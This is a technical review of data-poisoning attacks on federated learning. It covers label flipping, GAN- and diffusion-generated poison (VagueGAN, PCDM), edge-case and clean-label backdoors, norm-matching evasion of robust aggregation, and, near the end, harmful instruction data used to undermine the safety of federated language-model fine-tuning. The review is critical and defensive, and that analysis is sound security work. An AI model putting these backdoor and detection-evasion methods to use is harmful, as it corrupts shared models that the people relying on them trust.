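# Realistic poisoned data in federated learning: why detection is hard and damage appears late

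## Federated learning and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that never leave the people or organisations holding them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the trained copy to a central server. The server averages the copies into a shared global model and sends that out for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because typed messages and photos are good training material but too private to collect. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. Hospitals use it too. The Spanish and European Union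 data protection authorities, AEPD and EDPS (2025), describe a brain tumour project for which no single site had enough data.

The drawback of this privacy is that the server can't check the data, because only the client can see it. A client who wants to harm the model can train on corrupted data, which is called poisoning, and the server will receive a list of numbers that may look much like every other client's.

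### One round of averaging

Training goes in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, splits a round into five steps:

1. The server selects some clients.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this is stochastic gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the model a little in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples.
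4. The server collects the results.
5. The server changes the global model accordingly.

For a phone application the cycle typically repeats 500 to 10,000 times over one to ten days.

A client's trained model is a list of weights, called its parameter vector. The client's update is the difference between this vector and the global model the client started from. Even small models have long vectors. A simple digit recogniser that McMahan and colleagues trained has 199,210 weights, and their next-word predictor has almost five million.

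Their rule for combining the vectors, federated averaging, is a weighted mean:

w_new = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K

Here w_k is the parameter vector of client k and n_k is the number of examples it trained on. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the total n covers only the clients in that round. The server can also average the updates and add the result to the old global model, which gives the same answer because the weights n_k/n sum to one.

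Take a toy model with two parameters, a global model at (1.0, 2.0), and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Weight in the average | Parameter vector | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | (1.3, 2.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (1.4, 2.3) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | (0.7, 2.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) |

The first parameter becomes 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.27, and the second becomes 2.37. Without client C, the new global model would have been about (1.33, 2.37). C moved the first parameter in the opposite direction from the others and lowered the result by 0.06. This is a tenth of the distance between C's value and the weighted average of A's and B's, because C holds a tenth of the data.

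### What reaches the server

Each round, the server receives one parameter vector (or update) from each selected client, plus the count n_k, which it cannot verify. It receives no images, text or labels, and no record of the training run, such as which examples went into which batch or how the error fell. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that the server therefore cannot clean the training set, the usual remedy for poisoning in ordinary machine learning, and can filter only the updates.

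The updates do carry traces of the data. Wei and colleagues describe how a curious server can rebuild a client's image by starting from a dummy image, computing the update it would cause, and adjusting it until that update matches the one the client sent. This works better on small batches and in early rounds. But it is a privacy attack, and using it to check clients' private photos for poison would defeat the purpose of the system. Many systems hide even the individual updates from the server. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that a server can inspect local updates only without secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the combined result.

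### Unequal data and a changing cast

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples amount to a random draw from one common pool. Real clients almost never meet this condition. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the ways in which they fail it:

- People write the same word with a different slant.
- Kangaroos turn up in Australian photos and hardly anywhere else.
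- Houses look different around the world.
- Two people attach different labels to the same sentence.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

McMahan and colleagues measured how this affects training by dividing 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, first at random and then sorted so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With ten clients per round, the same network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the random split and 229 on the sorted one. The sorted split is an extreme case, and Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) that this easy digit dataset can make methods look better than they would on harder images. Non-IID data do not always slow training. On Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, McMahan and colleagues reached their target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 after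 shuffling the lines. They suspect that a few roles with very many lines explain most of the difference.

Honest clients with different data return different vectors, so an honest client whose user labels sentences in an unusual way may be hard to distinguish from a client that has falsified its labels.

In the phone setting, which the survey calls cross-device, the clients also change from round to round. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of millions or billions. Any one phone will probably take part at most once, and the server may have no lasting identifier for it. In the cross-silo setting, 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks usually all take part in every round under known names. The server can average updates without knowing who sent them or what those clients sent before. McMahan and colleagues recommended discarding updates after use, for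 privacy, which rules out any test that follows a client over time.

Sampling also makes poisoning intermittent. Tolpegin and colleagues ran most of their experiments with 50 clients, five of them malicious, and drew five clients per round. If every client is equally likely to be drawn, about 58% of such rounds contain no malicious client.

### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, which in federated learning means sending the server an update the attacker has crafted.

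A data poisoner is more constrained than a model poisoner because every update it sends has to come from real training on some dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), which has a slope of either 0 or 1 with respect to each input. No choice of data can produce a slope of 7, but a model poisoner can write down a 7 and send it. Every data poisoning attack is also a possible model poisoning attack, but how far the reverse holds is an open question. Data poisoning still has an advantage for the attacker, because it requires no tampering with the training software and its updates come from the same procedure as honest ones.

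Attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning changes its answers only on chosen inputs. The survey treats these as two ends of a continuum, since an attack might spare only a small group of users. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that untargeted damage is easier to notice than targeted damage. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that clean training would have given 85%, and will assume that 80% is the best the task allows.

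Realistic poisoned data fall under a narrow threat model described by Tolpegin and colleagues, in which the server is honest and a minority of clients are malicious. Each malicious client can change only the data on its own device, not the training program, other clients' data or the averaging. It does not need to know what kind of model it is training.

Researchers disagree about how large a minority of clients to assume is malicious. Earlier work on untargeted attacks commonly assumed 20 to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that even 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. From published surveys and conversations with practitioners, they estimate that the realistic maximum for phones is 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In a group of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the clients, and *Advances and Open Problems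 in Federated Learning* warns that a single client could have an enormous impact in such a setting. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree about untargeted data poisoning, which had no effect in their cross-silo experiments, even against plain averaging.

The simplest data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels every example of a source class in its data as a target class, such as every dog as a cat. Tolpegin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. With 40% of clients malicious, the global model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% because dogs make up a tenth of the test images.

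Label flipping is crude, and anyone who could look at the data would spot it at once. The flipped labels also push the weights behind the "dog" and "cat" outputs in the opposite direction from every honest client. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that flipping more examples makes the resulting update longer, so the attack becomes easier to notice as it gets stronger. Subtler attackers generate or alter examples so that the image and label match.

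### Distance, direction and error rates

Most tests on parameter vectors use a few standard measures. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' entries. In the toy example, A and B are 0.14 apart, while A and C are 0.60 apart. The distance between two clients' updates is the same as the distance between their parameter vectors, because the shared starting point cancels. The norm of an update is its length, which is the client's distance from the old global model. All three clients' updates have a norm of exactly 0.5, so a test of length alone would not flag C.

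Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two norms. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The updates of A and B score 0.96, while those of A and C score only 0.28. Comparing full parameter vectors instead would hide most of the difference between A and C, giving a score of 0.98, because both vectors still consist mostly of the global model they started from. Servers often look at distance and direction together, but according to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), a harmful update can keep both within the plausible range. Some model poisoning attacks search for the most damaging update within a set distance of the honest ones.

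Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. Plotting each client's update along the first two directions reduces a million numbers to a single point. For the three toy updates, the first direction runs almost exactly along the first parameter and accounts for about 99% of the spread, with C alone at one end. Tolpegin and colleagues applied PCA to the weights behind the output for the suspected source class, using updates from about 190 rounds. Malicious and honest updates formed separate clusters even when only one client in fifty was malicious. This is encouraging, but the labels were crudely flipped, the data were IID, and the researchers judged the separation by eye. PCA picks out the largest differences whatever their cause, and with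 non-IID data these may well be differences among honest clients.

A test's detection rate is the share of malicious clients it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest clients it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, so the detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 9 malicious clients and about 50 honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic share of malicious clients for phones. At that share, 10 of 10,000 clients are malicious, and the same test flags 9 of them along with about 500 honest clients. NIST similarly notes that anomaly detection in computer security needs very low rates of both kinds of error. In federated learning, the honest clients most likely to be flagged are those with unusual data, and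 the global model can learn things from them that it can't learn elsewhere.

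## Poisoned data that look real and lower overall accuracy

An attacker can lower a model's accuracy without changing any labels. A client can label its dog photos "dog" and still make the global model worse at recognising dogs if the photos are bad enough. Researchers first studied flipped labels and added noise, then poisoned images produced by a generative model. The two attacks that matter most here are VagueGAN, from 2023, and PCDM, from May 2026. A group based mainly at Beijing Jiaotong University built both, and the measurements of them below are its own.

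### From flipped labels to generated images

Adding random noise to real images is the simplest step beyond label flipping. The labels stay correct, so the client's mix of labels looks normal, but part of each training step goes into fitting the noise. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks on the CIFAR-10 photos. With 30% of clients malicious, light noise lowered the global model's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, heavy noise by 3.2 and flipped labels by 3.4. Although noise did slightly less damage than flipping, Sun and colleagues report that it still makes the client's update a statistical outlier.

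A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes new images instead of damaging old ones. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator takes in real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Write p_real(x) for the probability density of real images at an image x, and p_gen(x) for the density of generated ones. The best possible discriminator then outputs

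D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

Training adjusts the generator to raise this number on its own images. In theory, training ends when the two densities are equal everywhere and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

*Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack of this kind on federated learning. The attacker first behaves like an honest client while training a GAN to imitate images that only other clients hold. It then uses the imitations to produce poisoned updates, which it scales up before sending. *PoisonGAN* (2021) developed the idea into two attacks, one with flipped labels and one with backdoors, which are hidden patterns that trigger a wrong answer. The global model guides the GAN, because each new version carries information about the other clients' data.

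In this early work, the GAN only supplies data that the attacker lacks, and the attacker still has to corrupt it. Scaling an update is also model poisoning, so a client that can change only its data cannot do it. Sun and colleagues tested a reduced version of PoisonGAN that adds generated images to the client's data and then flips labels. It lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for label flipping alone, so the generated images had almost no effect.

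Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues (2023) point out in *GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems* that an attacker who relies on the global model also has to wait until it is good enough. In their attack, the malicious clients instead pool their images and train a GAN before the first round. The task was to classify 4,639 photos of grapevine leaves as healthy or as having one of three diseases. The attacker gave the generated leaves random labels and added them to the real data of the malicious clients, which made up 30% of the total. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 25 to 30 points below that of the clean model, and three robust aggregation rules recovered only 5 to 7 points.

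This loss, reported by an unrelated group, is larger than any that Sun and colleagues measured. But the poison is only half realistic because its labels are random. With four classes, about three in four labels are wrong, and a plant pathologist with access to the data would notice the errors.

### VagueGAN and its weakened generator

A well-trained generator is of little use to an attacker who wants to keep the labels correct, because good images with correct labels are good training data. *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) describes how VagueGAN addresses this with a suppression factor, which deliberately weakens the generator in its competition with the discriminator.

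The attack turns the malicious client's own dataset into vague images that could pass for legitimate ones but carry noise. A model that trains on them probably learns features that real images don't share and misses some of the fine detail that distinguishes similar classes.

The 2024 paper supports this by deriving a relation between the densities of poisoned and real images, in which the suppression factor sets the gap between them. The relation can't hold for every possible image. Both densities must integrate to one, so if poisoned images are rarer than real ones in some region, they must be more common in another. The relation is better treated as a heuristic that more suppression gives vaguer images. The harm depends on where poisoned images are more common than real ones, which the relation doesn't specify.

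GANs also tend to produce images that resemble one another, a failure called mode collapse. A client that trains on such images returns parameter vectors that stay unusually close to their own average over many rounds. The same group built a detector for this pattern, called MCD.

### PCDM and its leftover noise

Sun and colleagues designed PCDM, short for Poisoning-Oriented Conditional Diffusion Model, to avoid this uniformity. A diffusion model learns to make images by removing noise. In training, the client takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

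x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the image fades until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate a new image, the client starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise the network estimates. Every image starts from different noise, which helps keep the results varied.

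PCDM departs from this in two ways. First, the client adds a random "poisoning vector" to the network's input at each step, which disturbs the finished images. The vector's average controls how far the images shift from the real data, and its spread controls how much the disturbance varies from image to image. Second, the client uses far fewer steps than usual, with much more noise in each. The network can't undo such large steps accurately, so some noise remains in the images and damages the model trained on them.

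The input is the client's real images, their labels and the poisoning vector. The output is noisy but recognisable images with labels copied from the real data. The client trains on these images instead of its real ones, using the normal training program.

The paper's abstract promises "theoretical guarantees on attack performance", which is too strong. The central derivation approximates a poisoned image as

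x_poisoned ≈ x + Jμ + ½σ² zᵀHz

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the poisoning vector, z is standard random noise, and J and H describe how sensitive the image is to the vector (its slope and its curvature). Sun and colleagues conclude that μ shifts the images and that σ makes them diverse through the squared term. But the expansion leaves out a term, σJz. It averages to zero over many images, yet for small σ it is the main reason why one poisoned image differs from the next. The formula is also only about images. Nothing in the derivations puts a number on the accuracy that the global model will lose.

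Using fewer steps also reduces the computing time the attack needs. Training the generator and producing 3,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 seconds for an ordinary diffusion model. Sun and colleagues measured both times on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, although their threat model assumes that malicious clients get no outside help. A phone or a smart camera would need far longer.

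### Harm against realism

Suppose that all clients hold equal amounts of data and that a share m of them is malicious. Federated averaging then roughly minimises

(1 − m) × (error on real data) + m × (error on poisoned data)

If the poisoned images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the two errors are equal for any model, and the malicious clients have only contributed more training data. To do harm, the images have to differ from real ones in a way that matters for training. That difference also changes the client's update, which is all the server can examine.

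Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one does. They gave malicious clients data from an ordinary diffusion model, without the poisoning vector or the oversized steps, and these data did little harm. Accuracy fell somewhat on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photos instead of ten. They attribute this mainly to the small amount of data each client holds, not to anything hostile in the images. With 50,000 training images and 100 clients, each client has about 500 images, or five per class, which is very little for training a generator.

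They state the attacker's problem as a constrained optimisation:

maximise (accuracy without poisoning − accuracy with poisoning)

subject to s < S

Here s is the average distance between the malicious client's parameter vectors and those of the other clients over some period, and S is the server's threshold for raising an alarm. A client that can change only its data doesn't know S or see the other clients' vectors, so it has to guess how much harm it can do without raising an alarm.

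Tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, show the trade-off between harm and stealth. A stronger poisoning vector lowered accuracy further but also moved the client's parameter vectors further from the honest ones. Training the generator for longer, or giving it more steps, had the opposite effect on both. These results are hard to reconcile with the ablation, where Sun and colleagues write that adding the poisoning vector increased harm and improved stealth. A fair reading is that PCDM does more harm than the older attacks at a given distance from the honest vectors, but that increasing the harm still increases the distance.

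### How much accuracy falls

In the main experiments the server had 100 clients, drew 20 of them at random in each of 200 rounds, and combined the results by plain averaging. With 30% of clients malicious, an average round contained six malicious clients. With 5% malicious it contained one, and about a third of rounds contained none. These are the accuracies of the global model, in percent, when the data were IID:

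| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% malicious | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, 5% malicious | CIFAR-100, 20% malicious | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 76.3 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Label flipping | 75.7 | 72.9 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 46.7 |
| VagueGAN | 74.9 | 71.9 | 51.5 | 42.4 | 39.4 |
| PCDM | 74.1 | 71.7 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |

On CIFAR-10, PCDM lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points with 5% of clients malicious and by 4.6 points with 30%. The larger drop is only 1.2 points more than crude label flipping caused, so on this dataset the argument for using generated images depends more on stealth than on damage. On CIFAR-100, PCDM lowered accuracy by 18.4 points with 30% of clients malicious, twice as much as label flipping. Accuracy fell less on easier tasks, from 98.7% to 97.1% on handwritten digits and from 88.0% to 84.2% on Fashion-MNIST. My best guess is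 that CIFAR-100 had the largest drop because fine detail, which vague images lack, matters more for telling 100 classes apart than ten.

With 30% of clients malicious, non-IID data made PCDM more harmful on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 73.6% to 66.3%, but slightly less harmful on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 53.4% to 37.2%. When Sun and colleagues switched to ResNet-18, a stronger image classifier, and kept plain averaging, the same share of malicious clients lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.7 points on CIFAR-100. In their tests, robust aggregation limited the loss from PCDM in some cases.

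Sun and colleagues' results don't support their claim that PCDM is consistently more effective than the earlier attacks. VagueGAN did more harm in four of the eight comparisons on CIFAR-100: with 5% and 20% of clients malicious on IID data, and with 20% and 30% on non-IID data. Many of the remaining gaps are a fraction of a point, and the paper reports single numbers with no measure of variation between runs.

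There is also some doubt about which system produced the figures for the older attacks. After rounding, the figures match those in *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure*, which describes 60 clients with ten per round. The two papers appear to report the same runs but describe the system differently. If so, PCDM and VagueGAN may not have been tested under the same conditions.

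Malicious clients in these experiments send poison and withhold their real data, so with 30% malicious the global model loses 15,000 of its 50,000 real images. Some of the damage would occur even if those clients stayed away. The experiments also don't include a run on the 70 honest clients alone, so we can't tell how much of the 18.4 points on CIFAR-100 is due to the poison itself.

### How many clients an attacker can control

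In all these experiments, the attacker controls at least 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum for data poisoning on phones at 0.1% and argue that results at such high shares don't carry over to production systems. When they flipped labels on 0.1% of clients and used plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they report a loss of 2 points in their introduction and about 5 in their results.

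Even these losses came from attacks that were allowed a large amount of poisoned data. Each malicious client in the CIFAR-10 test could train on 50,000 poisoned examples, while the average honest client had about 50 examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic upper limit, and recommend that servers enforce such a limit as a low-overhead defence.

The main protection is the server's sampling of clients. In the CIFAR-10 test, one of the 1,000 clients (0.1%) was malicious, and the server drew at most 50 clients per round, so the malicious client took part in no more than one round in 20. Only honest clients trained in the other rounds. In the PCDM experiments, at least one malicious client took part in about two rounds in three, even at the lowest share of malicious clients.

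Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether the damage from slow poisoning accumulates. They trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients carrying out model poisoning, the stronger kind of attack. Accuracy kept rising under two robust aggregation rules, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm-bounding, which only shortens updates that exceed a set length. This is good evidence against a slow collapse, at least for that share of clients and those defences.

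Their argument about cost applies mainly to model poisoning. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or take over other people's, evade malware scanners, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app company could reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too.

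However, an attacker may not need real phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1, while its figures imply about $100 for a compromised device. In a system with 3,400 honest clients, adding 179 fake ones (5% of the total) lowered accuracy by 1.44 points despite norm-bounding, and adding 1,458 (30%) lowered it by 17.04 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this possibility by assuming that production systems keep fake accounts out. They add that a provider that can't do so should fix its account checks before it deploys federated learning. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well those checks work, which training experiments can't settle.

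They also argue that data poisoning is weak by nature, because every poisoned update has to come from some real dataset. But *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) works backwards from the harmful gradient an attacker would like to send to data points that produce a similar one. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the training points reduced a neural network to random guessing, which weakens the claim that data poisoning can never do what model poisoning does. The result is less relevant to realistic poison, since points chosen to reproduce a harmful gradient need not look like genuine images, and 1% is still ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow.

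Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only flipped labels, so generated images might do more damage when 0.1% of clients are malicious. Sun and colleagues never tested below 5%. Linear interpolation between their results for 0% and 5% suggests that PCDM would lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 0.04 points at 0.1%, which is far too little to measure. The true drop may be larger, since 5% malicious clients did almost half as much damage as 30%. Still, for a system with millions of phones and working account checks, the evidence favours Shejwalkar and colleagues.

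The evidence that poisoned data do little harm is much weaker for small federations. Five hijacked cameras in a network of 100 are already 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found no effect in cross-silo experiments with 50 organisations, but they assumed that the poison came from a small share of the organisations' users, such as a bank's customers. They spread those users evenly across the organisations or gathered them in a few.

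The appearance of the images also matters most in small federations. On a phone, nobody else can open the data, so a realistic image helps the attacker only if it leads to an ordinary-looking update. An honest hospital, however, can inspect the data its sources send and throw out mislabelled scans. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would then need poison with correct labels, but leave that case to future work. PCDM produces this type of poison, but Sun and colleagues tested it on simulated networks of devices, with photos of everyday objects, clothes and vehicles.

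## Poisoned data that change the model's answer on chosen inputs

A server that suspects an attack like PCDM can at least watch the global model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning removes most of that signal. Suppose that the inputs the attacker has chosen make up a share q of the server's test set. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × (accuracy on other inputs) + q × (accuracy on chosen inputs)

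If the chosen inputs make up 0.1% of the test set and accuracy on them falls from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points. That is less than the sampling error of a 90% accuracy measured on 10,000 images, which is about 0.3 points. If the test set contains none of the chosen inputs, overall accuracy need not change. When Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dogs as cats, dogs made up 10% of the test set, but most of the attacks below choose much rarer inputs.

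### Backdoors with a trigger

A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photo. The attacker copies some of its real examples, adds the trigger to the copies and changes their labels to the answer it wants. It then trains the model on both the copies and the originals, so the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. The server's test set doesn't contain the trigger, so q is zero.

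The mixture also affects the update. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, write the update of a client with some backdoor data as approximately

update ≈ (1 − λ) × (ordinary task part) + λ × (backdoor part) + noise

where λ is the contribution of the backdoor data. If λ is small, the update consists mostly of ordinary learning.

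A trigger can look ordinary, such as a slight warping of the whole image, a common word or a style of writing. But the attacker usually has to get the trigger into the input when someone uses the model, and a malicious client may not have the access to do that.

### Rare inputs with wrong labels

In an edge-case backdoor, the attacker picks natural inputs that rarely occur and trains the model to get them wrong, so the attack needs no trigger. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea. It defines a "p-edge-case" set as one in which every input x satisfies P(x) ≤ p for some small p above zero, where P(x) is the probability of x in the data as a whole. The inputs can have any labels. The definition excludes p = 0 because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect.

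They tried the attack on five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Photos (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional dress | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
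| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word |

In most runs, a single attacker took part in every tenth round. Wang and colleagues report that the attack also works when 0.5 to 1% of all clients are malicious. The attacker has to mix rare and ordinary examples, because the attack had little effect when the dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare ones. The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the same rare inputs with correct labels, because their training partly erased its effect. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of those inputs.

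On CIFAR-10, an attacker that changed only its data failed against both Krum and Multi-Krum. Krum is an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps several. Training on mislabelled planes tended to make the attacker's update unusually large. Scaling down large updates didn't stop the attack, because part of the backdoor still got through each time. On the tweets, the same kind of attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. A stronger version got past every defence tested by keeping each update within a set distance of the global model, but it counts as model poisoning because the attacker controlled the update as well as the data.

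Krum's success is less impressive than it looks because Krum seems to have detected rare data as much as wrong labels. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes, Krum never accepted an update from any of them. In another test, one of 91 honest clients had 588 extra, correctly labelled photos of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected that client along with the attacker, and the resulting model couldn't classify those planes.

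Wang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a network matches the correct labelling everywhere is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee, but a server may still find a particular backdoor.

### Clean-label poisoning

Anyone who could open the data behind an edge-case attack would find planes labelled as trucks. In clean-label poisoning, every label is right. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call one particular cat photo, t, a dog. In a well-known recipe called feature collision, it starts from a real dog photo b and searches for an altered photo x that minimises

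‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes from x just before its final decision, and β controls how closely x must resemble b. The resulting x still looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but φ(x) is close to φ(t), the network's representation of the cat. Training on x shifts the decision boundary, which may put t on the "dog" side.

Federated averaging makes this attack harder. The function φ changes whenever the global model does, so the attacker has to recompute its images during training. Honest clients with ordinary cat photos also push the decision boundary back, which probably makes unusual targets the easiest to attack. But a few altered images among many normal ones should change the client's update very little. These points are inferred from how the method works, since none of the experiments below tests it in this form.

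### Diverse honest clients and the number of attackers

When honest clients' updates point in many directions, they partly cancel out in the average, and a few attackers whose updates all point the same way might outweigh them. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, built an attack called CollaPois on this idea. The attackers pool their data and train a backdoored model X. In each round, every attacker selected to take part sends the difference between X and the current global model, multiplied by a random factor from a set range. The attackers don't train on poisoned data during the rounds, so this is model poisoning.

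They derive a minimum share of attackers for moving the global model towards X in a single round:

attackers / all clients ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread, in radians, of the angles between honest updates and the attackers' combined update. The derivation assumes the worst case for the attackers, in which honest updates counteract theirs. By this formula, with a = 0.9 and b = 1, as in the experiments, and σ = 0.1, the attackers need about 34% of clients when the mean angle is 1 radian (57°), but only 1.6% when it is 1.4 radians (80°).

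The second figure is far too low. The derivation approximates the cosine of each angle as 1 − (angle)²/2, which is accurate for small angles but poor near a right angle. With the true cosine, the requirement at 1.4 radians is about 15%. More diversity still lowers the number of attackers needed, but by much less than the derivation suggests.

The measured effect of diversity is small too. With 1% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 83.3% of triggered inputs when clients' data were most diverse and on 79.9% when they were nearly uniform. Lai and colleagues found that diversity made a modest difference for clients that poison only their data. They also observed that these attackers' updates scatter as the attackers' own data become more diverse, so the updates no longer reinforce one another. We can therefore learn little about realistic poisoned data from the link between diversity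 among honest clients and needing fewer attackers.

In their client-level results on FEMNIST, the backdoor worked 98.5% of the time for the worst-affected 1% of honest clients and 31.6% of the time for the least-affected half, a difference that an average over all clients hides. The clients most at risk had a mix of labels similar to the attackers' pooled data. Standard statistical tests on the angles and lengths of the updates found no significant difference between attackers and honest clients, and the usual three-standard-deviation rule flagged a malicious update only 3.5% of the time. But the attackers had adjusted their updates to blend in, which a data poisoner can't do directly.

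### Generated signals and ordinary norms

*Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2025) describes an attack that combines generated data with parameter vectors of ordinary norm. The target model sorts voltage signals from a power grid into five classes, and the attacker wants it to label one kind of harmonic distortion as a brief transient. The server computes the norm of each client's parameter vector, discards the clients with the largest and smallest norms, and averages the remaining vectors.

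The attacker first trains a generator against the current global model, which acts as the judge, to make up to 500 signals of every class. This fills in classes missing from its own data. It then trains a clean model on the generated signals and records its norm, M_clean. Finally it trains the malicious model on real and generated signals, with the target class relabelled, and minimises

(classification error) + |M_clean − M_malicious|

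The added norm term changes the training program, so a client that controls only its data couldn't use it.

When two of the ten clients were malicious and six were drawn per round, the global model gave the attacker's answer for 77% of the target signals, averaged over 100 rounds. Accuracy on the other four classes stayed above 99%. The malicious vectors usually passed the norm test, and in one setting they passed 99% of the time. The attack failed with only one malicious client. The simulation guaranteed a malicious client in every round, which a random draw would not.

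Overall accuracy fell in this case, from 100% to between 85 and 90%, because the attacker had chosen a whole class. A server with a test set would detect this drop at once. Trimmed mean, which discards extreme values separately for each parameter, reduced the 77% to 20%. Zhang and Sikdar show that an attacker can match the norm of an ordinary update, but that didn't get the poisoned update past every defence.

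### Harmful examples in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches an existing language model to follow instructions by training it on instructions paired with good answers. In federated fine-tuning, clients usually keep the original weights fixed and train small added matrices, a method called LoRA. They send only these matrices to the server.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with detailed, compliant answers. The text is fluent and each answer fits its instruction, so the examples have the same form as ordinary instruction data. Anyone reading them would still see that they are harmful.

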